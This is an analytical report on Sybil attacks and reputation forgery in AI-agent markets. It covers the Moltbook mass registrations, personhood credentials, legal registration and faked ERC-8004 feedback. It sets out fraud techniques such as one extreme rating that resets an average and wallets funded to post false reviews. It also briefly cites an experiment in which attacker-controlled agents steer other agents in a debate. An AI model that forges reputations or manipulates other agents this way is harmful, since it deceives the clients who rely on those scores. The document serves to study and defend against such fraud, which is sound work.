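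The remedy depends on the kind of central authority that Douceur considered necessary, and it fails to the extent that people can borrow or buy other people's true identities. Somebody must also decide how wide each arena is. If an arena covers all agent services, a bad record affects its owner in more places, but outsiders can connect more of the owner's activities. For agents, the irreplaceable name would have to belong to the principal. A company can create new agents whenever it likes, so a limit of one name per agent would achieve nothing.

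### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

In the worked example, the gain from cheating did not depend on the agent's reputation, so a more valuable name was always a stronger deterrent. In practice, clients trust a well-regarded agent with more money, so it has more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this conflict.

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe an agent's standing. Its reputation level measures how good its ratings are, and its maturity measures how much recent evidence supports them. Together they determine demand, the amount of business that clients entrust to the agent each period. In the numerical work, demand is the square root of reputation level times maturity, so an agent with perfect ratings and almost no history gets little business.

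In each period the agent either works honestly or extracts once. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on the business it handles and chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. If it extracts, it takes a much larger share of the business at once, pays a reset cost and starts again under a new identity with almost no reputation. The reset cost covers setting up the new identity and rebuilding trade. In the baseline, the fee is 6% of the business and extraction can take 70%. The reset cost is 0.05, on a scale where the highest possible demand is 1, and a new identity starts at 0.01 for both level and maturity.

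The arithmetic is simplest when reputations change so slowly that the agent can treat demand as constant. With a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent income of 6% of demand is worth ten times as much, or 60%. Cheating brings in 70% of demand, minus the reset cost and plus the very small value of the new identity. An agent with a demand of 0.2 stays honest, because honesty is worth 0.120 and cheating 0.095. An agent with a demand of 1 cheats, because honesty is worth 0.600 and cheating 0.655. Agents switch to cheating when demand exceeds about 0.45.

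A better reputation increases both what the agent can steal now and what it can earn later. Without stakes, and with slow-moving reputations, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

share a cheat can take > fee / (1 − discount factor)

If the discount factor is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the right-hand side rises from 0.6 to 1.2 and the inequality no longer holds, so honest work is worth more than cheating at every level of demand. The result therefore depends heavily on how often clients arrive and how long the operator expects to stay in business. Nobody has measured either for agents that might cheat.

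Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, on a grid of 300 reputation levels by 300 maturity levels, and measured the fraction of these states in which cheating was the best choice. That fraction generally fell as agents placed more weight on the future, and it was generally smaller when a cheat had to start again under a new identity than when it kept the old one with a lower score. The second result gives little support to disposable identities, because the punishment for a cheat that keeps its identity is mild in this model. It receives one very bad rating and retains its whole history.

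The slow-reputation formula closely matched the full solution when each period's new evidence had a weight of 0.1%. It became less accurate as the weight rose towards 20%, and a better reputation then raised the temptation in some states and lowered it in others.

Gatta and colleagues then add stakes, which are deposits proportional to the business an agent handles that the agent loses if it cheats. Larger stakes generally reduced the number of states in which cheating was profitable, and in one slow-reputation case they eliminated cheating. But a stake also ties up money that an honest agent could use elsewhere. If that cost is high enough, a larger stake can bring a busy agent closer to cheating, although they show that it never makes an honest agent cheat in the slow-reputation limit and under their other assumptions. Larger stakes also lead honest agents to provide lower quality, because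 extra business becomes less profitable and a good reputation less worth building. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, which is calculated in the section on escrow and bonds.

These results come from theory and chosen parameters, not market data. The model also assumes that clients always entrust more business to an agent with a better record. Clients who understood the danger could limit how much they paid in advance, but each would need to know how much the others had already paid.

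### Identities that software creates and runs

Douceur opened his paper with a remark by Judith Donath, who studied online communities, that some people claim one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy used to limit how many a person could create. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares Sybil attacks by agents with fake product reviews, which required hiring teams of people. An operator can now have software create, run and coordinate the identities.

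Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents posted, commented and voted there, and earned a reputation score called karma. Three days after the launch, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and alter the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), the site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site did not limit the rate of registration, so a short program running in a loop could create millions of accounts. It also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script.

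One of Wiz's own researchers, Gal Nagli, may have created a third of the 1.5 million agents. NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?* (2026) reproduces a 31 January post in which he announced that his agent had just registered 500,000 accounts. If the total included those accounts, the remaining agents averaged about 59 per owner. He later said in Nolan's *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (2026) that he could register a million agents in minutes.

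Most registered agents did little or nothing. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found posts or comments from only 55,932 of them over fourteen days. But four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of the total at the time, almost all on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which Li takes as evidence of a single operator. However, their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, which Li admits could point to several operators, though it could also mean that one program deliberately varied its wording. In that case, a filter for repeated text would have missed the accounts, and only their timing revealed the coordination.

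The four accounts' share of comments later fell to 0.5%, which Li links to action by the platform. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* (2026) reports that Moltbook's central operator reset every agent's key after the breach. The operator could also have limited registrations from the start but had not done so. An open blockchain registry has no operator with these powers. Transaction fees make mass registration more expensive there, but they have not prevented the bulk registrations described in the previous section or, as later measurements show, Sybil activity in ERC-8004's feedback.

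Software also makes whitewashing cheaper, because an operator can prepare replacement names in advance. Suppose the operator in the worked example has only enough work for one established agent. It can have software do occasional small jobs under a second name until that name completes its ten-period trial. If the operator then cheats under the first name, it can switch to the second immediately and avoid the loss of 22.87 dollars. It pays only to prepare the next spare, which may cost much less.

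An attacker may not need to register any identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also uses the term "Sybil attack" for cases where one agent takes control of others and makes them act on its behalf. It cites an experiment by Cui and Du in which groups of agents debated a question, and a minority controlled by the attacker argued confidently enough to move the rest towards the attacker's answer. A limit of one identity per person would not prevent this, because each hijacked agent could have a different, genuine owner.

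## Making identities scarce or tying them to accountable people

ERC-8004 gives an identifier to any address that pays the transaction fee. A stricter registry could charge a substantial fee for each identifier, or require proof of something that is hard to have twice, such as a human body or a registered company. Either way, another identity is worth acquiring if it earns the operator more than it costs, regardless of who receives the money.

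### Entry fees and deposits

With an entry fee, the operator sends the fee along with the registration, and the registry's contract creates an identifier only if the money arrives. Nobody has to show who they are. If each extra identity earns V dollars before it becomes useless and the fee is F, then

profit from n extra identities = n × (V − F)

Suppose the translation company uses each new name to take one client's 10 dollars and disappear. If each name carries a fee of 2 dollars, the company makes 50 × (10 − 2) = 400 dollars from fifty names. With a fee of 12 dollars, it loses 100 dollars. A fee of 9 dollars would reduce the company's profit but would not stop it, since it would still make a dollar on each name.

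Each additional identity often earns its owner less than the last, and in those cases a fee per identity can limit how many the owner registers. If the company registers false clients to praise its work, the first ten reviews might each add 30 dollars to its profit and later ones only 5 dollars. At a fee of 12 dollars per client, it would register ten.

The fee therefore has to match what someone can earn with a false name, which varies widely between markets. But a registry open to everyone has to charge sellers of one-cent queries and sellers of translations the same fee. The table shows how a 12-dollar fee would affect three honest sellers in their first year.

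| Seller | Profit before the fee | Share taken by the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Translation company, 10,000 orders at 5 dollars' profit | 50,000 dollars | 0.02% |
| Student's translation agent, 6 orders at 5 dollars' profit | 30 dollars | 40% |
| Database agent, 2,000 queries at half a cent's profit | 10 dollars | 120% |

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personhood credentials* that paid website subscriptions are hardest on people with low incomes and don't deter the most profitable abuse. The tiny payments that agents make through x402 are an even weaker barrier. U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents* points out that one operator can run a large number of agents that all make these payments.

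A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest sellers, who give up only what the money could have earned elsewhere. At 10% a year, that is 1.20 dollars on a deposit of 12, although the student still has to find the 12 dollars. The drawback is that a cheat gets the deposit back too unless somebody proves the cheating. If the registry catches one cheat in four, it needs a deposit of more than 40 dollars to deter a 10-dollar theft, and it needs someone with the authority to decide who cheated. Deposits also do less against whitewashing than against a Sybil attack. An operator that escapes detection can withdraw the money from its old name and put it behind the next one, whereas a fee has to be paid again each time. (Bonds that cover one particular job come up later, with escrow.)

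### Proof that a distinct human stands behind the agent

A personhood credential is a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person who has not received another from the same issuer. Adler and colleagues base the idea on their belief that AI systems cannot pass as people offline or break modern cryptography.

To enrol, a person gives the issuer evidence that originates in the physical world, such as a passport or a visit in person. The issuer checks that it has not given this person a credential before and then sends one to the person's phone. When a website or other service later requests proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the holder has a valid credential without revealing which one. The phone can also compute a code from the credential and the service's name. A person's code is always the same at one service, so the service can detect a second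 registration, but it is different at every other service, so services cannot match the codes to each other. World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, calls this code a nullifier. According to docs.rs' *world id primitives*, World derives it from the user, the service and the action.

A service that accepts only such credentials can permanently ban a cheater without learning who they are. Friedman and Resnick intended their irreplaceable names to make this possible.

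An agent cannot enrol, so it has to use a human's proof. World released a tool for this, AgentKit, in beta in March 2026. The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents* reports that World's product chief compared the arrangement to a power of attorney. The owner first has their iris scanned by a device called the Orb, then registers the agent's wallet in AgentBook, a smart contract that links wallets to verified humans. Browserbase, a browser service for agents, describes this registration as a one-time step.

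Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes how the company's search service then handles these agents. When an agent without an account sends a query, Exa replies with code 402 and a challenge, which the agent signs with its wallet's key. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and gets an anonymous number for the human behind it. All of that person's agents share one allowance of free searches. If any are left, Exa answers the query. Otherwise, the agent has to pay in USDC.

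In June, World extended AgentKit to individuals who use ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code or Codex, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World began offering its checks to banks in October. World's own blockchain has also adopted the escrow standard ERC-8183, and developers there can reserve the roles of client and evaluator for verified humans, according to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*.

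Free searches are an easy test because an extra identity gets you only a few cents' worth of them. Where an extra identity is worth more, people will rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them over to bots, much as people already solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) for a fraction of a cent.

The rent then acts as an entry fee. If fifty strangers each lend a credential for 3 dollars, the translation company can commit its fifty thefts and keep 50 × (10 − 3) = 350 dollars. The credential still helps, because each stranger can sell only one place at each service and loses it if the company is caught. That should raise the rent, but not for lenders who never meant to use the service themselves. Issuers can also make holders prove themselves again at intervals, so a borrower has to keep going back to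 the lender, but honest holders must go through the same checks.

A thief who steals a credential can act as its owner until the owner notices, and services may suspend the owner for what the thief did. With AgentKit, the thief may need only to copy the agent's wallet key, which is stored on the computer that runs the agent. The issuer can cancel a stolen credential and issue a new one, but Adler and colleagues warn that if this is too easy, the limit of one per person breaks down. A holder could sell a credential and then report it stolen to get another.

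One person may also have good reasons to run many agents. AgentKit allows this, and U.Today explains that platforms can see that the agents belong to the same human, so they can set limits per person. Adler and colleagues give the example of an auction buyer who sends in several agents with low offers to make the seller think that the item is worth little. The trick would fail if the seller could see that one person was behind all the agents, even without knowing who that person was. The translation company's fifty false clients would likewise count as one person, if whoever reads their reviews asks for the proof.

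Counting humans works less well for organisations. A platform that runs a purchasing agent for 500 customers gets one allowance if its manager registers the wallet, and gets 500 only if every customer has an iris scan. A dishonest company with fifty willing employees can present fifty distinct humans who are not independent of one another.

Honest users also have to be able to enrol. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and a scheme based on iris scans requires access to a scanner. Even with a perfect credential, the research agent learns only that somebody is behind the translation agent. The group would need that person's name to recover its 10 dollars through a court.

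### Verified businesses and people

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term identity binding for authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. For example, the translation company might send a verifier its business register entry and evidence that the applicant is authorized to act for the company. The verifier checks both and signs a verifiable credential that names the company and its agent's public key. The research agent can check this credential before it pays.

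The name does not have to be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

Verifying the company or person behind each identity limits an operator to as many identities as it can find companies or people to put forward. If setting up a shell company costs 100 dollars, verification works like a 100-dollar entry fee, which is enough to deter 10-dollar thefts but does little to deter theft by an agent that clients trust with thousands. Unlike a fee, verification also leaves a record of who set up the company. Honest operators have to complete paperwork and disclose information about themselves, and a student who trades under their own name gives up more privacy than a company does.

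Existing identity systems are weakest at proving authority, which is what businesses most need from them. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports a November 2026 assessment by Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank. She rated national systems strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partly able to establish on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that somebody may represent a company. In her assessment, nobody has yet built a way to confirm that a particular action is within an agent's authority.

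Verifiers can also be careless or corrupt. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it, presumably because a seal is most useful to those with something to hide. The same could easily happen in a market that pays verifiers per approval.

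Identifying the responsible party may not bring accountability either. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined a public database of harms involving AI and found no correlation between having an identifiable responsible party and better accountability. Many incidents in which large technology companies had both developed and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. Incidents with no known developer, mostly deepfakes, prompted the strongest demands for legislation. This is only weak evidence about small commercial disputes, because public reactions do not show whether victims recovered any money. But it is a reason not to assume that an identified operator will take responsibility for harm unless someone can force it to.

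### Legal registration and who would be liable

Legal registration is meant to supply that compulsion. Hadfield and Koh point out that firms must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and that this makes others willing to sign contracts with them. They describe two ways to extend the arrangement to agents.

The law could require every agent that enters into contracts to be registered to an identified person or organisation, which would be liable for everything the agent does. The research group would look up the translation agent and sue the company listed. However, Hadfield and Koh explain that few legal systems hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor prevent. Even a human agent's acts usually make the principal liable only if they fall within the authority the agent had or appeared to have. Those limits are hard to apply to a software agent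 whose only instruction was to make a million dollars. Hadfield and Koh conclude that new liability rules will probably be necessary, and that these will affect how developers build agents.

Alternatively, the law could treat the agent as a legal person, as it treats a corporation. The agent would own assets that a court could seize to pay its debts. Clients would recover only what the agent had. If it took 10 dollars from each of fifty clients and has 100 dollars left, each client gets 2 dollars back. A legislature could require a minimum amount of assets, but that would work like a deposit and burden small entrants in the same way. For fields such as law and finance, Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of licences that require specialised training for the agent.

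*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving IDs to instances, which are smaller than an agent business. An instance is roughly one session of an AI system with one user. Its ID contains a unique identifier and information such as test results, past incidents, or which other instance created it. The paper works through an implementation in which deployers, the companies that run AI systems for users, would create the IDs. That would be harder to arrange for people who run a model on their own machines. The ID would also need a cryptographic link to the instance's output, because otherwise an attacker could attach a reputable instance's ID to another instance.

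The 2024 proposal would impose only light duties. A payment service might slow down requests without an ID, but the proposal recommends that instances without one keep their access and that deployers begin with limited experiments. An ID can help an investigator find the parties, but it doesn't settle who pays for damage. The 2025 paper on infrastructure, which Hadfield co-wrote, also leaves liability open. It proposes making it possible to tie agents to a legal identity, without necessarily requiring it, and notes that an employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its actions and their employer might each bear part of the responsibility.

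If registration is voluntary, cheats will not sign up. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach that gives deployers an incentive to register. Basic registration gives the agent an identifier that makes it visible to the legal system. Standard registration also records the agent's purpose, its degree of autonomy, the data it may use and the deployer responsible for it, and gives the deployer legal protections in return. In a related point about credentials, Adler and colleagues argue that operators with nothing to hide have a reason to disclose, so clients can draw conclusions about those who do not. This inference depends on disclosure being cheap, because otherwise many honest operators, such as students, will also stay unregistered.

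### Standards and official work in late 2026

No common way to identify agents across companies is in general use. Three groups discussed the problem at the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists them as the working group on OAuth, the standard by which users let one application act for them at another; WIMSE, a group on the identity of running programs; and an exploratory session on tracing delegated actions. In a joint session, the first two discussed the difference between the identity of a piece of software and that of one running copy. The same difference makes it hard to tell apart a thousand agents behind one ERC-8004 identifier. Flanagan suspects that deciding when to use these mechanisms will be at least as hard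 as developing them.

The American standards agency NIST is at an early stage too. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February and received about 650 responses. An August post warned that people were sharing their own login details with their agents. NIST has since summarised the responses, and is looking for baseline requirements for identifying agents, telling them apart from people and establishing who delegated what to them. Most respondents would rather extend existing standards than write new ones.

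DNSid, designed by Innovation Labs, gives an agent a lasting identity tied to an existing domain name, with cryptographic proof. Innovation Labs is part of the domain-registry company Identity Digital, and Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, joined the lab's advisory council in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that the company has already submitted DNSid to the internet's main standards body. What a client can learn from the identity depends on who owns the domain, as with an agent card on a website.

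Governments and international bodies have also begun working on registration and identity. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* mentions an Estonian plan to give agents digital identities and a Chinese national standard with a single identity framework for all agents. The European Union requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems, which *Law at the Speed of AI* regards as a first step. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has set up a group on identity for humans and agents, and the group's first in-person meeting is scheduled for 30 November.

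In the meantime, companies make their own rules. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, partly because it did not identify itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* notes that Amazon only asks agents to identify themselves with a line of text in each request, which does not prove who sent it.

### Privacy and gatekeepers

The main objection to these measures is that identifying an agent can expose the person who uses it. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. These instructions reveal far more than a visit to an airline's website would. If services can tell that several agents belong to the same person, they can piece together much of that person's life. Chan and colleagues add in the 2025 paper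 that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers.

Defenders reply that a service can learn that an agent is accountable without learning who its user is. Personhood credentials reveal the holder's name only to the issuer, and the issuer does not learn where the holder uses them. Flanagan agrees that a service can verify an agent's authority without identifying the person who granted it. The cryptography supports this reply, but a deployment can still reveal what the credential hides. In the procedure that Exa describes, every service consults the same AgentBook contract. Two services that look up the same wallet would presumably get the same number for its owner, whereas nullifiers would have prevented them from linking the owner's activity. U.Today also notes that x402 payments leave a public trail. A cautious owner would need a separate wallet for each service, and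 even that might not help if AgentBook gives all the wallets the same number.

The other worry is that whoever issues or checks identities becomes a gatekeeper. Indicio, which sells a rival technology, argues in Biometric Update's *Indicio* that a company running a central list of agents would see every booking they make and could charge for each check, and that the agents would stop working if the list went down. Adler and colleagues worry that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. They also note that some existing schemes have ties to a cryptocurrency, which complicates the issuer's motives. Adler and Hitzig, two of the lead authors, were affiliated with OpenAI, though the paper endorses no particular system.

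They propose having several issuers, each limited to one credential per person, so that someone rejected by one issuer can go to another. Audits would help keep the issuers honest. But one person could then get a credential from each issuer. If a service accepts five issuers and cannot match their records, the translation company's owner can register there as five different people. And if large services accept only one issuer, the others offer little protection to anyone it rejects.

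## Reputation registries and how their scores are forged

A client that cannot find out who runs the translation agent can still look for feedback from earlier clients. ERC-8004's Reputation Registry, a smart contract that works alongside the Identity Registry, publishes this feedback. It checks about as little as the Identity Registry does, and on the three blockchains with the most feedback, much of the feedback appears to come from a small number of operators.

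### What a feedback record contains

To rate the translation agent, a client sends the agent's number and a value to the contract. The value is a whole number, and a separate field gives the number of decimal places, so 9977 with two decimals means 99.77. Two text labels, called tags, describe what the value measures. The remaining fields are the web address of the service and, optionally, a link to a file with further details and a hash of that file (Quicknode, 2026). The record also shows the reviewer's blockchain address. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* suggests that online catalogues let people award one to five stars and store each star as 20 points under the tag "starred".

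The contract refuses feedback from the agent's owner and from any operator the owner has authorised. Xiong and colleagues explain that every other address can write any feedback without registering, paying a deposit or ever having dealt with the agent. The translation company can get round this ban by creating a new wallet and sending it enough money for the transaction fee. Reviewers can revoke their own feedback, but the agent's owner cannot delete it. Anyone can attach a response to a record, for example to show that the client got a refund or to mark the rating as spam.

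In the August 2025 draft of the standard, a provider had to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback. A later revision on Ethereum's standards site kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed contract has dropped both rules. The authorisation rule was a weak defence, since the translation company could have authorised fifty false clients and refused a real client it expected to complain. The designers wrote in the revision that Sybil attacks remained possible. Now that the rule is gone, both honest critics and false clients can leave feedback without the provider's permission.

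### Turning records into a score

The contract calculates an overall score on request rather than storing one. Its summary function takes a list of reviewers' addresses, and optional tags to filter by, and returns the average of the matching unrevoked records. The reader therefore decides whose feedback to count, and that choice can greatly change the result. Suppose three real clients gave the translation agent 40, 50 and 60, and seven wallets belonging to the translation company gave it 100. The average is 85 if the reader counts all ten ratings, but 50 if the reader counts only the three clients' ratings.

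The summary function requires a non-empty list of reviewers. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software kit that reads the registry, describes this as a precaution against Sybil attacks. But another function returns every address that has rated the agent, so a careless caller can defeat the precaution by passing that whole list to the summary function.

Most clients have no list of reviewers they trust, so they are likely to rely on a score someone else computed. Quicknode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)*, a well-documented example, averages only ratings between 0 and 100 that have one of 16 approved tags. On blockchains without a Validation Registry, this average makes up about 59% of an agent's score. Another 23.5% depends on the number of different reviewers divided by the number of ratings, and the rest is higher when reviewers have revoked fewer ratings.

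The formula includes defences against a pattern described by Quicknode, in which about 1,500 addresses each submit a single rating of 100 under the tag "helpful". If an agent has at least 20 ratings and they are nearly identical, the formula cuts their average to a quarter, so the agent in this example would score 56. If half the wallets gave 97 instead, the ratings would vary enough to avoid the cut and the agent would score 99, provided it received no more than 30% of all ratings under any one tag. An honest agent with 50 varied ratings averaging 90, all from ten regular clients, would score only 75. The formula treats having many different reviewers as a sign of honesty, but an operator can create reviewers more easily than an honest agent can find new clients.

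### The records on three blockchains

Besides the 173,473 registrations, Xiong and colleagues collected all 155,300 feedback records on Ethereum, BSC and Base from the launch of ERC-8004 to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Agents with a valid file and a declared service** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| **Agents with feedback** | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
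| **Feedback records** | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| **Reviewers** | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Most registrations did not lead to a service that anyone could use. On BSC, 79% of agents had a valid registration file, but only 4% had a valid file that named a service. Owners who registered without a link to a file seldom added one later, and most who did added it within a day. A valid file had to carry the exact type label in the standard. A quarter of the agents on Base had a file that failed this strict test, though some of those agents may work perfectly well. Only 0.9% of agents had both a fairly complete file and an owner who had returned to the registration after setting it up, but an agent can run for months without its owner touching the registry.

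Most agents on Ethereum and BSC had no feedback. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* similarly found that, up to 9 June 2026, about 95% of agents on Ethereum had never received feedback from a client, and agents rarely rated each other. A commenter pointed out that agents may evaluate each other without recording it on a blockchain. OB-David agreed that Ethereum's data miss a good deal, largely because of its high transaction fees. An agent without ratings may therefore still have many satisfied clients.

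Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before clients can trust it. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few ratings must not be enough to move the average arbitrarily. Each rating must reflect a real transaction, and manipulating the average must cost more than it earns. The registry's averages met none of these conditions.

### Ratings on different scales

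If one satisfied client gives the translation agent 5 out of 5 and another gives it 100 out of 100, the contract returns an average of 52.5. In Ethereum's records, nineteen ratings under the tag "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter were 86 or higher, so some reviewers evidently used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale.

Many values are not ratings. The designers wanted the field to hold response times, revenue and investment returns as well as opinions. Base had 764 values above 100, of which 730 were revenue figures. All 2,946 records tagged "trade" on Base had the value 0, and all 957 tagged "miner-vouch" had the value 1. These values probably mean no and yes, but in a plain average they count as very low ratings. Filtering by tag avoids the worst mixtures, but it does not help when reviewers use different scales under the same tag. The standard does not assign each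 tag a scale or designate any tag as the overall rating.

The study also compared the scores of 159 agents that had feedback on both BSC and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.05, so an agent's reputation on one blockchain barely predicted its reputation on the other.

### One rating can set the average

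Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and an attacker wants to move the mean to *t*. The existing ratings add up to *nm*. If the attacker adds one rating *x*, the new mean is

(*nm* + *x*) / (*n* + 1)

Setting this equal to *t* and solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. An attacker can bring that mean down to 0 with a single rating of 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. The contract accepts this rating because its limits are ±10³⁸. An attacker can use the same formula to raise a mean. If the translation agent has four ratings with a mean of 40, one rating of 5 × 95 − 4 × 40 = 315 raises its mean to 95.

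An attacker can outweigh a large number of honest ratings by submitting a single, more extreme rating, at no extra cost. Xiong and colleagues calculate that an agent would need at least 10³⁶ ratings before the contract's limit on the size of a rating constrained the attacker. The victim could restore its old average by submitting a rating of about +155,000 from a second wallet, but the average would then depend on who had rated last. The attack works only if the reader counts ratings from the attacker's address, so it fails against a reader who accepts feedback only from known clients.

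Limiting values to between 0 and 100 makes a single rating almost harmless. A rating of 0 would then reduce the mean of the agent with 1,552 ratings from 99.9 to 99.84. But an attacker can still lower a mean of *m* from *n* ratings to *t* by submitting *n*(*m* − *t*)/*t* ratings of 0. Lowering this agent's mean to 90 would take 171 ratings, which would cost 46 cents at the median fee on Base of 0.27 cents per rating. Raising a score takes even fewer ratings if the agent has little feedback. An agent with ten ratings averaging 40 needs fifty false ratings of 100 to reach 90, at a cost of about 14 cents.

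A median depends on how many ratings lie on each side of it, not on how extreme they are, so an attacker who wants to set it needs more false ratings than there are honest ones. For the agent with 1,552 ratings, that would take 1,553 false ones and cost about 4.19 dollars on Base or 85 dollars on Ethereum. But rated agents on Base had only 4.3 ratings on average, and outnumbering four ratings with five false ones costs less than two cents.

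Another rule could count each reviewer only once per agent. The 1,181 records that one address on Base submitted about the same agent would then have counted as one. An attacker would have to fund a new wallet for each rating, but that did not deter whoever was promoting three agents on Celo, another blockchain. Sentinel8004's *ERC-8004 on Celo Mainnet* reports 1,797 wallets there with exactly two transactions each, one to receive money and one to leave feedback.

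### Ratings without a transaction

A reviewer can link to a file containing proof of payment or the number of a completed task, but the contract doesn't require or check this evidence. Xiong and colleagues found neither kind of evidence in 95.4% of the records on Ethereum whose files they could retrieve, 98.7% of those on Base and 100% of those on BSC.

Some of these reviewers might have been real clients who left out the evidence, so the researchers looked for any sign that reviewers on Base had ever made an x402 payment to anyone. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. This test can pass reviewers who never paid the agent they rated. It can also miss real clients who paid by another method or from a different wallet, or who used a free service, but they probably don't account for all of the other 94.9% of feedback.

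Few records included proof of payment. On Base, the study's test for coordinated reviewers, explained below, flagged 92.6% of the feedback with a proof and the same share of the feedback without any evidence. A reviewer can write anything in the proof field, including the details of somebody else's payment.

But of the 770 records on Base with a proof, 669 gave the authorisation number of a real payment, and all but one of those payments went into the same shared escrow contract. The test flagged 713 of the 770, so at least 612 flagged records refer to a real payment. The operators behind them may have paid agents they controlled, or copied the numbers from other people's payments. The test may also have flagged real clients.

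### What a forged score costs

The median fee for one feedback record was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues treated a score of 90 as the threshold for trust and found that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one false rating to reach it.

The researchers compared the cost of a false rating with the x402 payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with at least one attributable payment, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times that cost, and the mean was $16.74. Both figures exclude payments made through escrow or to wallets shared by several agents, so these agents may have earned more.

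A forger gains only the extra income that a better score brings in, not the agent's whole past income. That extra income may be small, and it is zero if clients ignore the scores. But an agent that has received 70 cents needs to gain only 0.4% more to cover the cost of a false rating. A company that plans to take 10 dollars from each client and send nothing can afford thousands of false ratings for every client it cheats.

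### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

A new wallet is empty, and its owner has to pay a fee to submit feedback, so someone usually sends it money first. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder, then to that funder's own first funder, and so on. If address A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to one group that leads back to A. The researchers also joined groups on different blockchains if the same address had funded both. They excluded funding from smart contracts because these are often shared infrastructure. They then flagged reviewers who shared a source of money and recalculated every agent's score without those reviewers' feedback.

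| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers flagged** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| **Feedback from flagged reviewers** | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| **Rated agents left with no feedback** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Another table in the study gives slightly different figures for the last row (15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%). On either set of figures, most rated agents on BSC and Base got their entire reputation from flagged reviewers. BSC had only 76 reviewers, so about 45 of them wrote nearly all of its feedback.

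The behaviour of some groups strongly suggests automation. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder wrote 90 records about three agents, and 89% of these ratings were 100. A group of twenty on BSC wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of that blockchain's total, including 6,295 in a single day. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave a rating of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets made no further transactions. The wallets received their money through a smart contract, so the basic test would have missed them. The researchers found the operator by checking who had triggered the contract's payments.

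It is less clear that all the flagged reviewers were trying to raise agents' scores. On Ethereum, for agents with feedback from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, removing the flagged feedback lowered the median score by 11 points. The drop was 15.9 points among those with a valid file and a declared service, which clients are most likely to consider. This looks like promotion. But on BSC, removing the flagged feedback raised the median by 9.1 points, and an operator promoting its agents would be unlikely to rate them lower than other reviewers did. On Base, removing it made almost no difference.

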